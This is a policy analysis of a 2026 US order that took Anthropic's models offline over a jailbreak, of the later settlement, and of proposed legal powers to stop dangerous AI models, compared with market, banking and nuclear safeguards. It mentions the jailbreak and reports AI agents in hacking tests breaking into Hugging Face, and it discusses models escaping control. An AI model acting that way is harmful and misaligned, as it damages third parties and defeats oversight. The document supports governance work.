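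On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, because its users were the general public. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

By then the order had alarmed US allies. Gizmodo reports that President Trump had refused a request from the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, for an exemption. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), some European lawmakers described the US power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to have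 its own AI.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners would get access at first, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers one by one.

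OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical cyber threshold in its framework. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government therefore wanted more caution than OpenAI's threshold required. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it complied because the government asked, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

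CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

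OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but a company in its position would find that hard. Two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's models offline, and an official had told Axios that anything at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, described the result as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

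The delay was still much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because no customer lost a model they already relied on. The delay also addressed only what customers might do with the model. Starting two days after the public release, agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI hacking tests that included GPT-5.6 Sol among the models.

### The order from signal to review

Officials acted on a single jailbreak, and the public accounts don't suggest that they knew how often attackers were getting past Fable 5's safeguards or what those attackers obtained. They may have had better evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning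 from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Proof that a hostile group was using the jailbreak would have justified far more urgency than a researcher's demonstration.

The government had published no threshold, and the classified benchmark for cyber abilities was not due until August. The government later said that models at Mythos's level must go through the administration. This is a rough capability threshold, and it explains why officials did not act against GPT-5.5 even though that model could reproduce Amazon's results. But officials announced the rule after the launch, so Anthropic could not have followed it. They also had not objected when Anthropic told them about the launch in advance.

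Officials also gave different conditions for lifting the order. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the order, cited another official as saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Others reportedly wanted safeguards that could not fail. Anthropic could meet only the first of these conditions.

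Anthropic says that it received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It knew about the jailbreak because Amazon had reported it, so it could examine that part of the case. But nobody had shown it the intelligence about attackers, so it could not respond to that.

Export control was a poor fit for the danger. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic could not. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. The order shut the models down for everyone only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) suggests that the US government may also have worried about theft of the models' weights. Export law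 suits that danger better, but taking a model away from its users does not protect its weights.

Milder steps were available. Anthropic could have sent a much wider range of cyber requests to Opus 4.8 while CAISI tested the jailbreak, or the government could have limited Fable 5 to approved organisations, as it later did with Mythos 5. Sacks says officials first tried a milder step, asking Anthropic for a fix. Anthropic has not published its answer, but it clearly thought the jailbreak too minor to justify a recall. If it refused even a temporary restriction, it shares responsibility for what followed.

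Nobody independent reviewed the order while it was in force. Anthropic could apply for licences only to the department that had issued the order. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from most of the usual federal rules on judicial review, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. No court decided whether access to a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once the models were back, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

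A negotiated settlement ended the order. The new classifier and CAISI's tests presumably helped, but the government never published the standard Anthropic had to meet. Other developers therefore cannot tell from this case which jailbreaks would lead to a shutdown or how to get a model back online.

### For and against the government

On 12 June officials had good reasons to move quickly. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model open to the public, and Anthropic itself had warned that such models could be too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Amazon had found a way past those safeguards within days, despite thousands of hours of testing. If the jailbreak gave attackers access to the model's full abilities, each day spent arguing would give them another day to use it. Neither officials nor the outsiders who said there was nothing to worry about could tell from Amazon's examples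 whether it did.

A delay was also useful even if this jailbreak was minor. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks, so it made sense to let hospitals, banks and government agencies repair their systems before millions of people had access to the model. The government had no AI law that would let it order a short pause. It could allow the models back online later, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

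The main case against the order is that officials acted on weak evidence and then took too long to check it. CAISI could have tested whether the jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level abilities, perhaps within days. The harm was also less reversible than it looked. Customers lost a model without warning, and defenders could not use it to repair the systems officials were worried about. Companies may also become less willing to report jailbreaks if a report can lead to a shutdown. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government.

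Political motives are harder to assess. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Hegseth's reaction doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility. Without published criteria for the order, though, outsiders have no good way to rule that out.

A halt of a few days to test the jailbreak is much easier to justify than one that lasted until a deal was done. Suppose, with invented figures, that 18 days offline cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million, and that a major attack would cost $10 billion. The shutdown would be worth its cost only if it reduced the chance of an attack by at least 5 percentage points. At the same daily rate, a three-day halt would cost about $83 million and need to reduce the chance by only 0.8 points.

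### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific:

- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help officials test both.
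- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and provide its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its promise to share information may be the most valuable because, if Anthropic keeps it, officials will hear about serious jailbreaks from the company that can measure them, rather than from Amazon's chief executive during a call on another subject.

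The commitments apply only to Anthropic, and their full terms are not public. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, which had sued over the order on Legion's behalf, notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. On the day the models went offline, Anthropic had itself asked for a transparent process set out in law, but the settlement did not include one. The government could therefore shut the models off again as abruptly as it did in June.

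## Powers proposed in 2026 and what would trigger them

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress, California's governor and AI developers all proposed clearer powers to stop a dangerous model. None had become law by the start of December. The proposals differ mainly on how close a disaster must be before officials can act, who gives the order, and whether the order can apply to a model still in training.

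### The proposals and their status

Lawmakers introduced two bills in the House of Representatives on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. One would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The government could restrict a model instead of shutting it down, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

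The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would impose duties that vary with the size of the developer, such as independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By late November an updated version had added an Office of AI Security, penalties for near misses and guaranteed access for evaluators inside companies, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Both House bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

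Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a third bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

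On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models. They were still seeking advice on the wording, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. A day earlier, California's governor recommended that the state set safety standards and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has promised to work on this with the legislature from January.

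Three more proposals come from Anthropic. The company published a framework in June, days before the order against its models. Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development on 30 November.

| Proposal | What would justify an order | Who decides | What they could stop | Effect on state law |
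|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | The government, after an outside evaluation | Release, including a model already released | Overrides it only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
| DHS bill (July) | A system capable of catastrophic harm | DHS | The system's operation | None reported |
| Senate draft (September) | A model judged unsafe | The government; the company can sue | Release | Overrides state AI laws |
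| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A danger, both foreseeable and imminent, that a model will kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do damage above $1 billion | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Overrides state laws on frontier AI; Anthropic is revising the wording |
| California's recommendations (November) | An emergency | The state | A model's operation; the state could also cap AI self-improvement | Would become state law |
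| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government | Dangerous models | States may go further |
| Updated FRONTIER Act (November) | A dangerous model | The federal government | Deployment | Sets a minimum for state laws |
| Amodei's essay (November) | Risky training, or a much stronger model | The government | Training; use of the new model to build the next one | States may go further in most areas |

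### Imminent harm and unacceptable risk

The draft bill's imminence test makes the power much narrower than the one in Anthropic's June framework. In the essay published with that framework, Amodei wanted the government to block models that posed "unacceptable risks". That could include a small yearly chance of a very large disaster, whereas an imminent risk has to be close. The draft differs from the June framework on this point, although an Anthropic spokesperson described it as representing that framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

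The draft also covers fewer dangers than the June framework. The threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, whereas the June framework included automated AI research as well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credits the draft with separate provisions on automated research and failures of containment, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act handled less well.

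An imminence test works best when officials know that an attack is coming. A biological attack would probably not meet the test in time, because an attacker might get a model's help a year before releasing a pathogen. Blocking the model then could prevent the attack, but the harm would not become imminent until the attacker no longer needed the model.

A judge might read "imminent" more broadly. In a 1996 case about polluted land, the US Supreme Court accepted that a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now, even if the harm comes later. A model that already gives people dangerous help could arguably meet that standard. But the case concerned an environmental law, and a developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had chosen to add "imminent" to a test that already required a foreseeable catastrophe.

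The narrow imminence test protects developers from political orders. In June, officials shut down two models because of one jailbreak, even though weaker models could reproduce its demonstrated results. Under this test, they would have needed evidence that somebody was about to use the jailbreak for a major attack. However, the test also prevents officials from acting on most kinds of growing danger.

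The SAFE AI Act's trigger, "serious and immediate danger", may raise the same difficulty, depending on how its sponsors define it. Bureau of AI points out that this phrase and California's "emergency" both leave the decision to judgement, without specifying what evidence would be enough.

### A rising indicator under three proposals

An invented case shows how much the wording matters. In January, a developer confirms four severe bypasses of its safeguards each week, in which users get serious help with cyberattacks. By March, it confirms 20 a week. An independent evaluator verifies that staff are reading as many conversations as before, so the increase is probably real. Nobody knows of a planned attack.

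If each bypass has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 2% at four bypasses a week. At 20 bypasses a week, the chance is about 10% over a year but only 0.2% in any one week.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would probably not get a court order. It could show that an attack was foreseeable, but a 1-in-500 chance in the coming week is hard to call imminent. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. The department would do better to wait for intelligence about a specific attack, which might arrive a few days before the attack or not at all.

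Under the DHS bill, officials could probably shut the model down, because it can contribute to catastrophic harm. But they could have done so in January too, since the model's abilities have not changed. The increase in bypasses would give them a good reason to act, but it wouldn't change whether they were allowed to. They could presumably also shut down a rival's model with the same abilities and much better safeguards, so a power this broad relies almost entirely on officials using it well.

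Anthropic's June framework fits this case best. Under it, the government could act if an outside evaluation and the rise in bypasses showed a significant risk of catastrophe, and its case would be five times stronger in March than in January. But the framework does not specify what probability counts as significant. If society accepted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the model's risk was already 20 times the limit in January, before the indicator rose.

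### Stopping a release and stopping training

OpenAI's two most serious incidents of 2026 involved models working on the company's own training or tests, so the power to block a release would not have helped. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. California's recommendations also cover training, calling for independent tests throughout a model's development and verified plans for containing it.

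Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) contains the clearest proposal for a government power over training. It proposes a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under this law, the government could block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

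Blocking training is harder to justify than blocking a release. A half-trained model has no users, so officials would have no misuse to count. They would have to rely on tests of earlier versions, alerts from the training system and forecasts of what the model will be able to do. A mistaken order would also leave the developer paying for idle chips. But waiting for better evidence doesn't help if the danger is that the model escapes during training.

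The speed limit avoids some of this difficulty because it does not depend on an estimate of danger. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models faster and faster with little human involvement.

How much this slows a developer depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the new model's help, and work goes half as fast with the old one. A 60-day wait would add 30 days, and a 90-day wait would add 45. If the new model could instead finish the job in 20 days and the old one worked a tenth as fast, the developer would complete during a 60-day wait only what the new model could do in six days, so the job would take 74 days instead of 20. The limit therefore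 has the most effect when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people would most need time to check it.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the limit itself. In the slower example, this would add only seven days. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious problem, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone. The company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

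Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger". Otherwise a developer could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements, none of which counted. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a rival could use the new model for its own research as soon as it went on sale. If so, the wait would mostly penalise the company that built the model.

### Agency orders and court orders

In June, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take both Anthropic models offline within hours. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the department would have to convince a federal judge before suspending a model. No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, so the draft would rule out most shutdowns like the one in June.

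The Senate draft reverses this order, so the government would block a model first and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. During a 30-day case, a dangerous model would stay in use under Anthropic's draft, while a safe model would stay off the market under the Senate draft. A court can put a wrongly blocked model back on sale but cannot undo a catastrophe, so there is a good argument for letting the agency act first when the potential harm is large. That argument is weaker if the agency has a history of acting on poor evidence.

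US judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings. Hashim reports that the draft requires the judge to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The department would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. A judge with no technical staff might therefore have to settle a dispute about model evaluations by comparing the two sides' experts, and the developer can probably afford better ones.

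Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Judges would probably consider both, since the threat of catastrophe is the reason for the hearing, but developers' lawyers would use a law that listed only the harm of blocking to argue against an order.

A law could combine both approaches by letting an agency halt a model for only a few days unless a judge extended the halt. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim's and TechSpot's accounts of Anthropic's draft mention a time limit on emergency orders. The June order showed why a limit matters, because it had no end date and Anthropic had to negotiate one.

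### Evaluators who report and evaluators who can block

Most of the proposals rely on independent evaluators but give them very different amounts of power. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, also from June, would make developers submit models to CAISI before release. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and a proper evaluation took 40, every model could be released before its evaluation was complete. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the budget to finish evaluations on time.

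Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to TechSpot, the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that found such a risk on the second day of a month-long assessment could therefore wait four weeks to report it. Starting the 72 hours at the discovery would be an easy improvement.

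Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators could also certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under the draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The payment condition would not prevent this, because a developer could replace a strict evaluator the following year.

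An evaluator has more power if a developer cannot release a model without the evaluator's approval. In his June essay, Amodei compares this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical tests before it can carry passengers. But a slow evaluator could hold back a safe model for months, and there are not yet enough qualified evaluators. Since there are only about five leading developers, Khan suggests that a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private evaluators.

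Embedded evaluators, a newer idea, work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee, instead of testing a finished model from outside. Amodei (2026) proposed them for the whole industry in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. The updated FRONTIER Act would guarantee them access. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares them to the defence officials who work inside weapons factories and watch production.

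Embedded evaluators could solve much of the information problem in the 2026 cases. They could see live risk indicators every day, check how many conversations staff had read, and notice when a company reclassified a severe case as a moderate one. On 27 June, an evaluator with no responsibility for OpenAI's schedule might have questioned the advice to let the hacking test continue.

However, an evaluator who can only write a report could not have stopped the test. Evaluators who spend years in one office may also come to share their colleagues' view of what is normal. The US nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power plants, moves them between sites partly for this reason. A law would need to protect embedded evaluators from dismissal by the company they monitor and let them report directly to an official who can act.

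### Penalties and state laws

Anthropic's June framework would base civil penalties on a company's worldwide revenue and increase them for repeated violations. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 1% penalty would be $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum for one violation. That would be enough to make a company hesitate to ignore an order. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much harsher measure, a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years, TechSpot reports.

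The updated FRONTIER Act's penalties for near misses need careful drafting. Penalizing developers for failing to report a near miss gives them a reason to report, but if they are penalized for having one, a developer that looks hard for problems will pay more than one that doesn't look. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could treat promptly reported near misses the same way and reserve fines for concealment and recklessness.

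The proposals also differ on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Anthropic argued in June that a federal law should override state laws only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's October draft would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although its blocking power is much weaker than the framework's. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would probably defeat the lawsuit that Public Citizen and others later filed in San Francisco.

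Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's Anthony Cimino conceded this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November Amodei went further and wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The SAFE AI Act outline and the updated FRONTIER Act follow the same approach.

Khan warns that an override of state laws can take effect as soon as Congress chooses, while a federal evaluation system could take years to build. There is still no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. If Congress overrode the state laws in 2027 and CAISI's methods were ready in 2029, then for two years developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

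### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. One version of the charge is that large developers want rules that only large companies can afford. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's blueprint, in which audits and evaluations would work like a toll on start-ups that reach the frontier.

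Size thresholds answer much of this objection. Anthropic's framework covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and a company of that size can afford an audit. The framework would still cover a start-up that raised $2 billion and spent $1.5 billion of it on research in a year before earning anything. But exempting that start-up would be hard to defend, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's profits.

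Other critics accuse Anthropic of writing rules that are too weak. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argues that companies tend to set standards they can meet. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against Anthropic more than one that cannot enforce them against everybody. The draft bill fits this description well because its imminence test and court hearing would each have helped Anthropic in June.

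Anthropic fairly replies that a government that can shut down a model without evidence or a hearing is also dangerous. After an order like the one in June, it is reasonable to want a judge involved. But that is not a reason for evaluators to certify themselves, or for the Commerce Department to be barred from ever setting standards for them.

The November plan is harder to dismiss as self-serving. It would let the government block Anthropic's training, leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Anthropic has also delayed its next model. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, though, so investors did not seem to see it as a great sacrifice. The plan is still an essay, and lawmakers will learn more from the revised wording of Anthropic's bill.

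Developers will influence any law because they know the most about their models, and they could also capture the regulator after it passes. Khan observes that an agency that keeps updating its standards is permanently open to influence from the most technically capable party, usually the developer. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would help limit that influence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have government laboratories, defence agencies and health agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. Developers could give evidence but would not choose the limits.

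Some critics think even the November plan does too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei replies that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and wants tighter export controls alongside talks with China. A 90-day wait between models is far too short if Lifland is right about how long safety research will take. No US proposal would let officials stop a model that a Chinese developer had trained and released for anyone to download.

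## Should a crossed threshold trigger action automatically?

Nearly all the powers proposed in the United States in 2026 would leave an official or a judge to decide, case by case, whether a model had become too dangerous. A legislature could instead fix some of the response in advance. Suppose a law sets a trigger at ten severe bypasses of a model's safeguards in a week. If the trigger is automatic, the model goes offline after the tenth confirmed bypass, without anyone having to decide. Under an act-or-explain rule, a named official must restrict the model or explain in writing why not. If the trigger is only advisory, officials see the count but may do nothing.

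Regulators of US stock markets, banks and nuclear reactors have used versions of these designs for decades.

| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous close | 7%, and again at 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| | 20% | Trading stops for the day |
| Bank's total capital, as a share of its risk-weighted assets | Below 8% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a recovery plan, normally within 45 days |
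| | Below 6% | The supervisor must impose at least one measure from a list, such as making the bank raise capital |
| Bank's tangible equity, as a share of all its assets | 2% or less | The supervisor must take over the bank within 90 days, or document why another course is better |
| Reactor's unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running | More than 3 (white) | An extra inspection |
| | More than 6 (yellow) | A broader inspection |
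| | More than 25 (red) | The most intensive inspection, and possibly orders |

### Circuit breakers in stock markets

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. The halts are meant to give traders time to think and find buyers. Preset rules determine when a halt begins and ends, so no official has to justify stopping or restarting the market.

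The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The group was judging its own industry's mechanism, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without it. But trading resumed each time, and the market never reached the 13% level.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. Both tripped on the first day. On the fourth trading day they tripped again, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening. Economists call this a magnet effect, in which people rush to sell as prices near the limit, before they lose the chance, and their selling pushes prices to the limit. China's two thresholds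 were also so close together that traders returning from the first halt had good reason to expect the second.

Circuit breakers respond to a number that a computer calculates continuously from public prices. The nearest equivalent trigger in AI is a model reaching the internet during training when it should have no access. Software can detect that, and a wrongly stopped run can resume from a saved copy, so OpenAI's decision to automate this stop makes sense. A count of severe bypasses is much less suitable because staff have to confirm each case and judge its severity. Only the last step would be automatic.

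### Banks and the duty to act or explain

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after the bank paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or the public insurance fund do. In the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Losses grew, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, the system of capital levels in the table. It leaves supervisors some choice of measures but makes delay harder as a bank weakens.

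The system did not prevent heavy losses in the next crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found in 2011 that more than 300 banks had failed since 2008, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. One reason was that capital is a late indicator. A bank can make reckless loans for years while its capital looks healthy, because the losses appear only when borrowers stop paying.

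Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top capital category at the end of 2022, so the rule that triggers action when a bank's capital falls too low did not require supervisors to intervene. The bank's bonds had lost about $15 billion in market value, but accounting rules let it leave most of that loss out of its capital. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen some of the problems earlier but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

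A regulator also helped a bank game the indicator. In May 2008 a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac count $18 million it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank in the top category on paper, but it failed in July. The regulator had its own reason to keep the bank in that category, since a lower one would have restricted the bank and exposed the regulator's own failure.

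Confirmed bypasses may be as late an indicator as capital, particularly for biological weapons, where the harm can come a year after the model helps. A duty to act when the number of confirmed bypasses rises would still be useful. If OpenAI's staff had been required on 27 June to stop the hacking test or write down why it was safe, they would have had to examine the alert more closely, though they could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

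### Colours and inspections at nuclear plants

Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated reactors on a colour scale from green to red. Operators report performance indicators every quarter. Inspectors also grade the problems they find, partly by how much each one raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. A problem that adds less than 1 in a million to that chance is green, and one that adds more than 1 in 10,000 is red.

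The NRC then looks up the combined results in an action matrix, where responses range from routine inspections to shutdown. A single white result normally leads to an extra inspection. The agency's most senior staff official must approve any departure from the matrix. The NRC therefore has to look more closely when an indicator crosses a threshold, but a decision to shut a plant still rests mostly on judgement.

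The GAO reported in 2006 that operators had submitted more than 30,000 indicator results over five years, and that fewer than 1% of them were worse than green. US plants may have been safe, or the thresholds may have been too lenient to tell good plants from mediocre ones. Operators also worried that counting manual emergency shutdowns would make control-room staff hesitate to order them. An AI developer would have a similar reason to hesitate if every pause counted against it.

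The system missed a dangerous fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been getting good ratings. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The previous November, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December because similar plants had cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

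Davis-Besse is evidence against relying only on indicators and against leaving everything to officials. The part of the nuclear system most worth copying for AI is the link between indicators and officials. If an indicator crossed its threshold, independent evaluators would automatically go into the company, with access to its records, to look for causes that the indicator did not measure.

### How sure an official needs to be

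Once evaluators report, somebody has to decide whether to restrict the model. A simple rule from decision theory is to act when

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm it would cause, e is the share of that harm the order would prevent, and C is the cost of the order, including the harm to people who rely on the model. Suppose a week's shutdown costs $200 million and would prevent half the harm from a $10 billion disaster. The order's expected benefit exceeds its cost if p is above 4%, because 4% of $5 billion is $200 million.

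Courts usually require much more certainty. In an ordinary US civil case, the party making a claim must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In this example, an official who waited until a catastrophe was more likely than not would let through dangers up to twelve times as likely as the one that justifies an order.

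But courts also issue temporary orders before they know who is right, and then they do weigh harms. In a 1986 case, the US appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant such an order if the chance that the claimant is right, multiplied by the harm of refusing, exceeds the chance that the claimant is wrong, multiplied by the harm of granting. A law on AI could also set the level of risk that justifies action separately from the standard of proof. For example, it could require the government to show that, more likely than not, the chance of disaster is at least 4%. The judge would then examine the evidence for the risk without having to find that the disaster would probably happen.

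The minimum chance depends heavily on the step. The figures here are invented, and H is $10 billion throughout.

| Step | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Minimum chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported technique | $5 million | 25% | 0.2% |
| Limit the model to vetted users for a week | $60 million | 40% | 1.5% |
| Shut the model down for a week | $200 million | 50% | 4% |
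| Shut the model down for three months | $2.6 billion | 50% | 52% |

A three-month shutdown requires about as much certainty as a civil judgment. Even if it prevented all the harm, the report behind it would need a more than 26% chance of being right. Blocking one technique can be justified even if the report is probably wrong.

A short halt is also useful because officials can learn something during it. Suppose p is 5%, and fixing a real fault would take four weeks offline, at a cost of $800 million. Ordering all four weeks at once is not worth it, since the expected benefit is only $250 million. If three days of testing can settle whether the danger is real, officials can start with a three-day halt, which costs about $86 million and has a 5% chance of being extended to the full four weeks. The expected cost falls to about $121 million for the same benefit, which justifies the short halt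 as long as someone runs the tests.

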